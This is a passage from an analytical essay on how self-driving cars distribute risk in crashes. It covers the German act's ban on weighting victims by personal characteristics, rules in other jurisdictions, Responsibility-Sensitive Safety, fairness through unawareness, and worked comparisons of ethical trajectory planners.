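It is harder to write software that respects both. Suppose a designer assigns a severity score of 1,000 to hitting an adult and 2,000 to hitting a child. The car will slow down sooner near children, as the StVO requires. But in an unavoidable crash, it will use the same scores and steer towards the adult, unless hitting the adult is at least twice as likely as hitting the child. The designer may have only wanted to make the car careful, but has also ranked lives by age.

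A safer design keeps age out of the severity scores. It can use age to predict that a child may run into the road or to trigger a lower speed, but neither use matters once a collision is certain.

### Does an injury estimate count as weighting?

In the previous section's example of two pedestrians, a planner that used each woman's own risk of death drove towards the 30-year-old, because she was more likely to survive. Its legality in Germany depends on whether estimating injury from age counts as a "weighting based on personal characteristics".

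There is a good argument that it is. The government's examples include physical constitution, which covers frailty. The planner would also endanger the younger woman because of her age, even though no line of its code assigns her life a lower value. Rule 9, on which parliament based the clause, prohibits "any distinction" of this kind.

The opposing argument is that predicting harm is different from weighing lives. The planner counts each death equally and uses age only to estimate how likely a death is. The act requires the car to reduce harm, which is hard to do while ignoring facts about who would be hurt. The word "further" may also support this argument, since it could mean that the car first estimates the harm on each path and then must not add weight based on who the victims are.

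European Union rules offer this side some support. They too prohibit weighting by personal characteristics, but they also say that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should account for road users' vulnerability. If vulnerability includes an individual's frailty, the two provisions are compatible only if using frailty to estimate injury does not count as forbidden weighting. But "vulnerability" could equally refer to broad types of road user, such as pedestrians, who are more exposed than people in cars.

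The stricter reading fits the German text better. The duty to reduce harm is general, but the ban on weighting was written specifically for cases where lives are at risk on every path. A government that wanted to allow estimates of frailty would be unlikely to have listed physical constitution among the things a car may not weigh. Under this reading, cars may cause some deaths they could have avoided, if the estimated effect of age on survival is right.

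A cautious designer can avoid much of the problem by using average injury risks for pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars. Under either reading of the law, the car may slow down earlier for an older person, but it must not choose whom to hit based on how many years each person has left to live.

### Did parliament avoid the hard case?

Kirchmair argues that the act fails where guidance matters most, in choosing between saving a larger and a smaller group. If the state forbids cars from saving the larger group, more people die. If it requires them to, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller group. Choosing at random would kill more people over time than always saving the larger group. If the state makes no rule, private companies decide who lives and who dies.

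He bases the state's responsibility on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges governments to protect life. On his reading, the article neither requires nor forbids cars to save the larger group, but governments must choose and justify their choice.

Kirchmair also thinks the hijacked-plane ruling is a poor guide to traffic. Shooting down a plane kills particular passengers with near certainty, while a car's software has to compare probabilities, such as a 30% chance of hitting three people against a 50% chance of hitting one. Road users also share similar risks every day, and none of them knows in advance which group they might be in. These differences weaken the comparison but don't fully remove the objection, because in some crashes the person on the second path would have been safe if the car had not swerved.

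He also complains, more practically, that software needs precise instructions. Two manufacturers can both claim to "reduce harm" while one counts deaths and the other counts serious injuries, so their cars may harm different people in the same situation.

The German government defends the restraint by arguing that detailed rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps, so an abstract rule gives programmers a better framework. The ethics commission had made a similar point in Rule 8, that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others is acting unlawfully, but a court may still excuse them after considering the circumstances. Nobody can make that kind of case-by-case judgement in advance for every car that runs a program.

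In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission also declined to prescribe solutions, partly because a car may have difficulty switching from ordinary risk reduction to a special procedure for dilemmas. The group wanted the public to help work out what cars should do.

These are good reasons not to write a catalogue of dilemmas, but they don't explain why parliament left out a rule on numbers. "Save the larger group" and "ignore the size of the groups" are both as abstract as the ban on personal characteristics. The constitutional dispute better explains the omission. Most German legal scholars believe that human dignity, which the constitution declares inviolable, forbids any offsetting of lives, so a law ordering cars to save the larger group might not survive in court. Public support for saving more lives, which nearly every survey has found, would not change that.

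Parliament could still have required manufacturers to publish the rule they use. That would not have resolved the dispute, but the public would know what the cars will do.

### Everyday driving and enforcement

The ban on weighting applies only when lives are unavoidably at risk, so it does not cover a car that yields less readily to Black pedestrians or passes them a little more closely.

Other rules cover part of this gap. The decree requires cars to give way to anyone who has priority, for example at a pedestrian crossing, and normally to stay more than three seconds from a collision with them. A car that failed to give way to some people at crossings would break this rule whatever their skin colour. But drivers can often choose whether to stop, as when someone is waiting to cross in the middle of a block, and the rules for self-driving cars don't specifically protect against unequal treatment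 in those cases. Kriebitz and colleagues stress that the act has to be read alongside general non-discrimination law. That law may help, but a pedestrian would first need evidence that the car had treated them differently.

Such evidence would be hard to get. The act requires the car's keeper to store 13 categories of data, including speed, position and weather, after events such as crashes and near misses. None of the categories describes the people the car encountered. An inspector could see that a car braked late but not whether it tends to brake late for wheelchair users.

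The manufacturer has to declare that its car meets the act's requirements, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand access to the software and algorithms. An inspector could find a table that gives each age group a different severity score, but a car that learned its behaviour from recorded driving may not have one.

### Rules outside Germany

The European Union's closest equivalent to the German act is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Under the original text, as Kirchmair quotes it, a car must not weight people by personal characteristics when it can't avoid a risk to human life, and it must not rank people outside the car below those inside. These prohibitions are firmer than the provision on vulnerability, which the car's strategy "should" take into account. Like the German act, the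 regulation has no explicit rule on larger and smaller groups.

The regulation remains in force. The Commission amended it in March 2026 to add rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026).

The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A parallel set of technical rules provides for monitoring cars once they are on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Monitoring could reveal unequal treatment, but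 only if someone records which people the cars endangered or failed to stop for.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details to a statement of safety principles that ministers must write. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Neither aim covers how safety is distributed among road users, so a fleet could halve total pedestrian injuries without becoming any safer for disabled pedestrians. The act's rules for automated taxi and bus services mention older and disabled people, but as passengers. The Highway Code already tells human drivers that children, older adults and disabled people outside the car are more at risk.

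China issued ethics guidance in 2025 for people who develop driving automation, rather than a binding condition for approving a car.

The United States had no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas when Kirchmair reviewed its law in 2023. Arizona, for example, required a driverless car to obey traffic law and to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system failed, but did not regulate whom the car could endanger in a crash. American manufacturers could therefore write their own rule or try to avoid having one, although NHTSA had warned in 2016 that software can contain an ethical rule nobody intended.

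## Leaving the ethics out of the code

Many engineers would rather not decide whom a car should endanger. A manufacturer could try to build a car that drives well enough to avoid such choices, always brakes in its lane, chooses at random, or cannot distinguish between types of people. These designs have advantages, but each still affects who bears the risk.

### Do well-driven cars meet dilemmas?

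David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's French article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He argues that, in theory, a self-driving car could not get into a situation where it can't prevent the crash. Engineers similarly argued in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) that a car facing such a dilemma has already made a mistake.

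There is a good case for leaving the ethics out of the code. The Moral Machine's dilemmas began with failed brakes, and the Osnabrück ones with obstacles appearing out of fog. A car that checks its brakes and slows down in fog should avoid most such situations. Waymo's David Margines, interviewed in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), also points out that software doesn't get tired, distracted or drunk.

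But Twohig's claim is too strong, because a car boxed in by traffic can't stop others from hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a proposal from the driving-technology company Mobileye, points out that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. Waymo also expects fatal crashes. It has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, according to Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025).

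The engineers are probably right that true dilemmas are very rare, but the cars will still do something when one occurs. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, argues in Libération's *Voitures autonomes* (2017) that refusing to choose is legitimate in a thought experiment but not once the cars are on the road. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), Tsipursky similarly asks what a robotaxi that is safer than a human driver on an average road will do in exceptional conditions.

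A more important reply is that cars distribute risk on every trip. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. It can pass close to the cyclist or to the oncoming cars, or it can stay behind and perhaps tempt an impatient driver to overtake them both. Whichever it does, the software has decided who faces more danger. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that attention to trolley problems hides other design choices that are "far more morally important".

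### Following distances and right of way

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They want a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for other people's reasonable mistakes. RSS has five basic rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
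- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The main argument for such rules is that driving records alone can't prove a car is safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours of driving and think society will demand a rate a thousand times lower. Showing that a car achieves this would take about 30 billion miles, over a hundred times Waymo's driverless total by June 2026, and every change to the planning software would restart the count. With RSS, engineers can instead prove mathematically that a car won't cause a crash if certain assumptions hold. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as a way of driving.

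The first rule shows how this works. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and might even be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The safe gap is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_rear, and the front car at a rate of at most b_front. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

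For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The safe gap is about 19 metres if the front car can brake at up to 6 m/s², 25 metres if it can brake at up to 10 m/s², and 35 metres if the designer assumes it could stop instantly.

The rear car can't know how hard the front car is able to brake, so someone has to choose a value for it to assume. A higher value prevents more crashes but slows traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and want regulators to help set the values. They designed RSS to formalise the legal duty of care, which depends on social norms, so they don't present it as free of ethics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

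The chosen numbers also affect which pedestrians the rules protect. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so the car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away. A response time of 1.5 seconds might better suit a distracted six-year-old, and the same formula would then give 4.5 metres. A designer who uses one response time for everybody has to decide whether it should fit a typical adult or a small child.

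RSS also relies on assumptions about what people will do. Pedestrians have priority in a typical residential street, but on some roads with a pavement the car may assume that nobody will suddenly run off the pavement into the road. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't step into its path. If a pedestrian crosses on red too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. This is a reasonable way to assign blame between adults, but a small child can't be expected to know the rules. RSS only sets a minimum, so a car can still slow down for a child at the kerb, and German law requires it to.

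The fifth rule implies an answer to the trolley problem. The car must take evasive action only if it can stay within its safety limits with respect to everyone else. It therefore may not swerve dangerously close to one person to save three, or bump the car in the next lane to save a pedestrian.

### Always braking in lane

A simpler policy is to brake as hard as possible and never swerve. Other road users can easily predict what the car will do, and it won't swerve into a bystander.

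Physics also supports this policy, because braking and turning share a tyre's limited grip. If a car uses 60% of its grip to turn, at most 80% remains for braking (√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8). A car that can brake at 8 m/s² in a straight line needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it used 60% of its grip to turn the whole time, it would still be going about 22 km/h after 12 metres. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) draws on vehicle dynamics and the car's limited information to argue that the interest in trolley dilemmas is misplaced.

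Braking in lane is often the best thing to do, but making it the only option puts the risk on whoever is ahead. If three people are in the road, one is on the pavement and the car can't stop in time, it will hit the three. This fits the German ethics commission's rule on uninvolved people but not the choices that most drivers made at Osnabrück. A manufacturer that allows only braking in lane is therefore making an ethical choice in favour of the commission's rule, though it may have good reasons for doing so.

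A rule that keeps the car in its lane can affect age groups differently even if it never mentions age. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds, while someone walking at half that speed takes five. If they cross equally often, the slower walker spends twice as long where the car might hit them, and many slow walkers are old or disabled. With no exceptions, the rule would also make the car hit a person when the next lane is empty.

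Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision or hurt the people inside the car. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports that it has injured test drivers at both companies.

In its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, NHTSA warned that programming "may establish an implicit or inherent decision rule with significant ethical consequences" even if nobody intends one. The agency wanted manufacturers to make these ethical decisions consciously, with input from drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

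In an everyday example from NHTSA, a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and an autonomous car can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line. Crossing would break the law in most states and risk a collision with an oncoming car, but waiting would leave the passengers stuck. The car will do one or the other, even if its engineers never discussed how to weigh safety, mobility and the law.

### Choosing at random

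If a car must hit one of two people and the expected harm is equal either way, a random choice gives both the same chance of being spared, regardless of age, sex or status. It causes no extra deaths on average, and it seems compatible with Germany's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics.

It is also better than an accidental tie-breaker. Many programs that look for the lowest score keep the first one they find. If such a planner lists its paths from left to right, it will choose the leftmost of any paths that tie for the lowest score. In Britain, where cars drive on the left, that could mean steering towards the pavement.

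However, estimated harms will rarely be exactly equal, so a designer has to choose how to measure harm and how small a difference to treat as a tie. In the earlier example, the expected number of serious or fatal injuries was 0.24 for the 75-year-old woman and 0.27 for the 30-year-old. A planner that treats differences of up to 20% as ties would choose between them at random. With a limit of 5%, it would always endanger the older woman. If it counted only deaths, the figures would be 0.060 and 0.030, and it would endanger the younger woman under either limit.

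A random choice between staying in lane and mounting the pavement would also endanger the bystander half the time. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger uninvolved people should therefore allow random choice only between people who are already in danger.

### Making the car blind to personal features

Bigman and Gray found that their respondents mostly wanted cars to treat people equally. They suggest that cars can do this by ignoring features such as age, sex and social class, or by not detecting them. Not detecting them offers more protection, because a car that ignores age might still estimate it, and an engineer could later connect that estimate to the planner.

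In 2020, Bigman and Gray also argued that ignoring personal features suited what cars could then do. Camera models have since improved so much that engineers must deliberately prevent them from using these features. This is hard in a system that turns video directly into a path, because there may be no separate variable for age to delete. Engineers could reduce each pedestrian to a box with a position, speed and size, but a box 1.15 metres tall probably contains a child. If the system also receives gait and clothing, these can reveal disability, sex or social status.

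Computer scientists call the removal of a protected feature from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness", and they have long known that it doesn't ensure fair treatment. The reason is easy to see in the formula for a group's yield rate, the share of encounters in which the car stops for its members:

yield rate for group g = Σ d(x) · P(x | g)

Here x stands for the inputs the model still receives, and d(x) is the chance that the car yields given those inputs. The group g doesn't appear in d(x), but if typical inputs differ between groups, P(x | g) differs too, and the yield rates can differ as a result.

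Suppose that drivers in a set of recordings yielded to 80% of white pedestrians and 60% of Black pedestrians. Half the pedestrians were in a neighbourhood where 80% of pedestrians were Black, and the other half were in one where 80% were white. Engineers then remove skin colour from the data and train a model to yield as often as those drivers did.

| What the model can use | Yield rate, Black pedestrians | Yield rate, white pedestrians | Gap in percentage points |
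|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 |
| Neighbourhood only | 66.4% | 73.6% | 7.2 |
| Several proxies that together identify skin colour 95% of the time | 61.9% | 78.1% | 16.2 |
| Nothing related to skin colour | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

Using only the neighbourhood, the model yields to 64% of people in the mostly Black area and 76% in the mostly white one. White pedestrians in the mostly Black area therefore get worse treatment too. With more proxies for race, the model reproduces the original prejudice more closely.

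Engineers can remove some proxies, such as neighbourhood, but not height or walking speed. The car needs these to predict where people will go and whether a parked van might hide them.

### What blindness costs and what it achieves

A car that could not tell children from adults could not take extra care around children. In the first section's example, the planner slowed for the child at the kerb but not for a second adult. A planner that can't tell them apart has to use an average risk for every pedestrian. When one pedestrian in 20 is a child, holding speed scores 0.145 and slowing about 0.209. The planner picks the lower score, so the car passes everyone at full speed, including the children. With these invented numbers, it would slow down only if more than about one pedestrian in eight were a child.

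The designer could instead make the car treat every pedestrian as a possible child. This would protect children without identifying them, and it makes sense outside a school. If the car did it everywhere, passengers would face constant delays. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also worry that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

Ignoring age and disability is therefore more useful in the part of the software that scores how severe a collision would be than in the part that predicts movement. Engineers can keep skin colour and social status out of both.

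This rules out the most blatant kind of learned prejudice, though not every kind. A planner that receives no estimate of social status, directly or through a proxy, can't give an executive's death a higher score than a homeless person's. If the planner has a fixed list of inputs, an inspector can check that the estimate isn't there and then look for proxies among the rest. Removing the feature can reduce unequal treatment even when some proxies remain. In the neighbourhood example, it reduced the gap from 20 points to 7.2.

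## Writing ethical weights into the planner

A car that always brakes in its lane, or that can't tell a child from an adult, still puts some people at more risk than others. Several researchers think designers should openly specify how much each person's risk counts and have the planner calculate with these weights. Their proposals differ mainly in who chooses the weights and which personal features the weights may depend on.

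### Probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) described a detailed design in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* and published the code. Their planner calculates the risk each possible path poses to every road user and includes that risk in the path's score.

The risk to a road user is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do. A neural network that predicts other people's movements supplies the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from American crash records, as the probability that the person suffers at least a serious injury. It depends heavily on how much the collision changes the person's speed:

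Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here A and B are the two road users, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

The harm formula leaves out age and sex, in line with the German ban. It distinguishes only between people protected by a vehicle and unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues also avoid an argument by declining to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But their scale treats all serious injuries alike, so in effect it weighs the two equally.

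The planner then combines four terms:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, to the power γ (at least 1).
- J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

The weights w determine how much each term matters. J_B favours the path that is best overall, and J_E discourages the planner from getting that result by putting the risk on one person. J_M comes from Rawls's idea of giving priority to whoever is worst off.

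The responsibility discount is the most contentious term. If a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule, the planner assigns them a value r between 0 and 1 and counts only the remaining 1 − r of their risk. Motorists get a small discount for the danger their vehicles bring to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the pedestrian discount will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. But a six-year-old who runs into the road may break the same rule, and a planner that ignores age would discount the child's risk as much as an adult's. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with someone who runs into the road to escape a pursuer.

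The discount shares the weight w_B so that the car never gains by endangering a responsible person. This works only if J_R is an average, like J_B, but the formula for J_R printed in 2022 omits the division by the number of road users. In a scene with three people, any discount above a third would make the total-risk part of the score improve as the responsible person's risk rose. The mistake is easy to correct, and anyone can find it because the formula is public.

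The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It uses a path that exceeds this limit only if no better one exists, so a car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking is too dangerous, even if its passengers are late.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran this planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, with the same weight for every principle. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left the car about as safe as the selfish one did and put much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

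The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes to compare. Other road users in the simulation never reacted to the car, so the researchers didn't test the responsibility term.

A carmaker that adopted this design would still have to choose the power γ, three weights, the responsibility discounts, the maximum acceptable risk and the balance between risk, speed and comfort. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on such values. They had already decided what counts as harm and which personal features to ignore, which brings the total to at least nine ethical choices.

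### One scene, three paths

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much these choices matter. A pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. A cyclist is riding in the next lane, and an empty van is parked at the kerb just short of the pedestrian. The car has one occupant and can take three paths. Each entry in the table is the probability of a collision times the harm.

| Path | Occupant | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total risk |
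|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.032 |
| B: steer between the pedestrian and the cyclist | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.020 | 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012 | 0.037 |
| C: steer into the van | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

The occupant's small risk on path A comes from a possible rear-end collision. On path B the car would hit the pedestrian harder, because steering leaves less grip for braking. Path C almost certainly ends in a crash, but probably a mild one.

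| What the planner minimises | A | B | C | Car takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.045 | A |
| Greatest possible harm to anyone | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | C |
| Greatest risk to anyone | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.045 | B |
| Average difference in risk | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 | B |
| J_B + J_E + J_M, with γ = 1 | 0.331 | 0.522 | 0.095 | C |
| J_B + J_E + J_M, with γ = 4 | 0.039 | 0.085 | 0.045 | A |

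If the car minimises total risk, it brakes towards the pedestrian. If it protects the worst-off person, as J_M does, it hits the van. If it equalises risk, it steers between the pedestrian and the cyclist. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a reply to the Munich design, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected that some of the design's principles can directly oppose each other, as they do in this case.

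"Protecting the worst-off" is ambiguous. The planner hits the van if the worst-off person is the one who could suffer the greatest harm, but takes path B if that person is the one who faces the greatest risk. Geisslinger and colleagues chose the greatest harm, so a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible injury counts as much in J_M as a near certainty of one.

A planner can't rely on equality of risk alone. If everyone's risk on path B rose by 0.05, the average difference between people's risks would still be 0.010, but the total risk would be about five times as high.

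Adding the terms together lets the planner reach a decision, but equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. With γ at 1, the harms in J_M are so much larger than the risks in the other terms that J_M almost entirely determines the result. Raising the exponent γ shrinks J_M, because the harms are below 1. At about 3.5, the car brakes towards the pedestrian instead of choosing the van. In this scene, changing γ alone is enough to shift the danger from the occupant to the pedestrian, though few people would recognise that setting an exponent makes that choice.

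Small errors in the technical estimates can matter just as much. If the chance of hitting the pedestrian on path A is 12% instead of 10%, that path's total risk rises to 0.038, and a planner that minimises total risk switches to path B.

### The other road user's view

More recent planners still use a risk score but calculate it from different factors. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that learns by trial and error. Its cost function treats all road users equally, penalises both average risk and unequal risk, and treats rare catastrophes separately from frequent minor harms.

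*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same manoeuvre can carry different risks for the people involved. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do, but its software has that information. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculated each risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. Their egoistic planner minimised the risk from the car's perspective, their altruistic planner the risk from the other road users' perspectives, and their collective planner the average of the two.

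In 683 simulated scenes, the collective planner exposed the car to 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic planner performed worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer. In one scene at a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited.

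These percentages are changes in calculated risk, not in injuries. Models of what other people expect a self-driving car to do are at an early stage, so the researchers set other road users' uncertainty by hand. The other simulated vehicles also didn't react to the self-driving car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party and in how well each can predict the other. The criticism about injury seems wrong, since the Munich formula gives a car and a pedestrian very different changes of speed in a collision, but the one about prediction is fair. The collective planner's plain average is also an ethical weight, because it counts the car's risk as much as the risk to others. Goodall would instead protect vulnerable road users first.

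### Ranking people by age

None of these planners gives a child's life extra weight. Evans and colleagues' design, Ethical Valence Theory, can do so through the valence it assigns to each road user. Their example ranks people in this order:

1. Pedestrians up to 18
2. Pedestrians of 65 and over
3. Young people in vehicles
4. Old people in vehicles
5. Other adult pedestrians
6. Other adults in vehicles

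This order is based on studies of whom people in Western societies prefer to spare. Under it, an adult pedestrian would move from fifth place to second at age 65.

The ranking applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. The planner then follows a "moral profile", which combines the ranking with the estimated harm. Under risk-averse altruism, it protects the highest-ranked person unless the risk to the car's passengers is severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects the passengers unless the risk to someone ranked above them is severe. A collision is severe if it changes a road user's speed by more than a set limit, typically the change that carries a 10% chance of serious injury.

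Evans and colleagues work through a dilemma in which a car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall.

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the young pedestrian |
| 54 km/h | Hits the young pedestrian | Hits the wall |

At 54 km/h, all three collisions count as severe. The altruistic car therefore gives priority to its passengers and runs over the young pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the wall. This follows from the rules, but a buyer who selected "altruism" would probably expect the reverse.

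The design requires at least six ethical choices: which features matter, where the age limits fall, how to rank the groups, which profile to use, what counts as severe, and what counts as a dilemma. Evans and colleagues accept that the design conflicts with rules against discriminating between potential victims, such as the German ethics commission's.

A simpler way to favour a child is to multiply the child's risk by a fixed weight. The results below are for the three-path scene with a child as the pedestrian and a planner that minimises total weighted risk.

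| Weight on the child's risk | A | B | C | Car takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.045 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.045 | B |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.045 | C |

The car changes from A to B at a weight of about 1.28 and from B to C at about 1.67. Weights of 1.5 and 2 both make the child safer, but the cyclist bears most of the danger at 1.5 (B) and the occupant bears all of it at 2 (C). A survey may show that people want cars to favour children, but a designer couldn't use that finding to choose between these weights.

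The responsibility discount can also cancel the weight. If the planner halves the child's risk because the child broke the rules by running out, a weight of 2 is effectively 1, and the car brakes towards the child again.

Evans and colleagues' ranking uses a threshold instead of an exact weight. Their altruistic profile would choose the van, because the occupant's 5% chance of serious injury is below the usual threshold. If that chance were 12%, all three paths would involve a severe collision. The car would then protect its occupant and brake towards the child, as in their 54 km/h example.

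### Braking in lane as the alternative

A car that can only brake in its lane takes the same path whether the pedestrian is a child or an adult. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that braking should be the default in all such crashes. He says current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status and sometimes can't count the people ahead. Swerving also adds uncertainty, because other road users may react unpredictably. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote the article as a doctoral researcher.

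He cites a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, which permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it meets three conditions. It must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, must not cause a collision with someone else in the car's new path, and must not force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. Path B fails because the car might hit the cyclist, and path C fails because it is more dangerous for the occupant.

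With the original numbers, braking in lane also has the lowest total risk. With a 12% chance of hitting the pedestrian, it would be slightly worse than path B (0.038 versus 0.037). No car could estimate these risks accurately enough for that difference to mean anything, which supports Hölzer's case for a simple rule. But if the chance were 50%, path A would have a total risk of 0.152, more than three times that of hitting the van. Estimation error is much less likely to explain a gap that large, so a rule that always keeps the car in its lane would be hard to defend in that case.

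### Weights learned from votes

Designers could also let the public set the weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this with about 18.25 million choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website.

The model describes each outcome by 23 features. Twenty are counts of characters, such as women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs, so the model uses sex, age, fitness and profession. The other three are the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

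The model gives each voter a list of weights β, one for each feature. It multiplies each feature of an outcome by its weight and adds up the results to get the outcome's value to that voter. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference in value into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The software finds the weights that best explain each voter's answers and then averages them across all voters. In a dilemma, the car would choose the outcome with the highest value under the average weights. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that many common voting rules would accept the same outcome if applied to the averaged model. This saves the car from consulting 1.3 million separate models in a split second.

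In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, the averaged model agreed with an estimated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, agreement was 95.1%. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the individual models may still be inaccurate, because each voter gave only about 14 answers and the software had to estimate 23 weights. In a separate simulation with just ten features, 30 answers per voter were enough to identify the right winner in 84.3% of cases.

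Averaging also gives more influence to voters with stronger preferences. Suppose two voters prefer saving a man to saving a woman by 1 point each, and a third prefers saving the woman by 3. The average favours the woman by a third of a point, although two of the three voters would usually save the man. The close agreement in the tests suggests that such reversals were rare, but the designer still has to decide whether strength of preference should count.

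Averaging many voters' answers may cancel out much of the noise from uninformed or careless ones, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect, but it will not remove a prejudice that most voters share. Because the dilemmas were forced choices, some weights may also reflect features that voters used only to break ties. Anyone who used this method would need to screen the features before fitting the model, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney exchange.

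The researchers question whether sex and profession should affect who lives. They also note that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. The learned weights couldn't be used to choose among the three paths above, because nobody on the website had to compare a 4% chance of hitting a cyclist with a 90% chance of a mild crash.

Some of the same researchers later used the method to allocate donated food in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen people involved in the work, including donors, recipients and volunteers. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Well-informed voters and more answers seem to solve part of the problem, but almost everyone uses the roads, so it is harder to identify the equivalent voters for driving.

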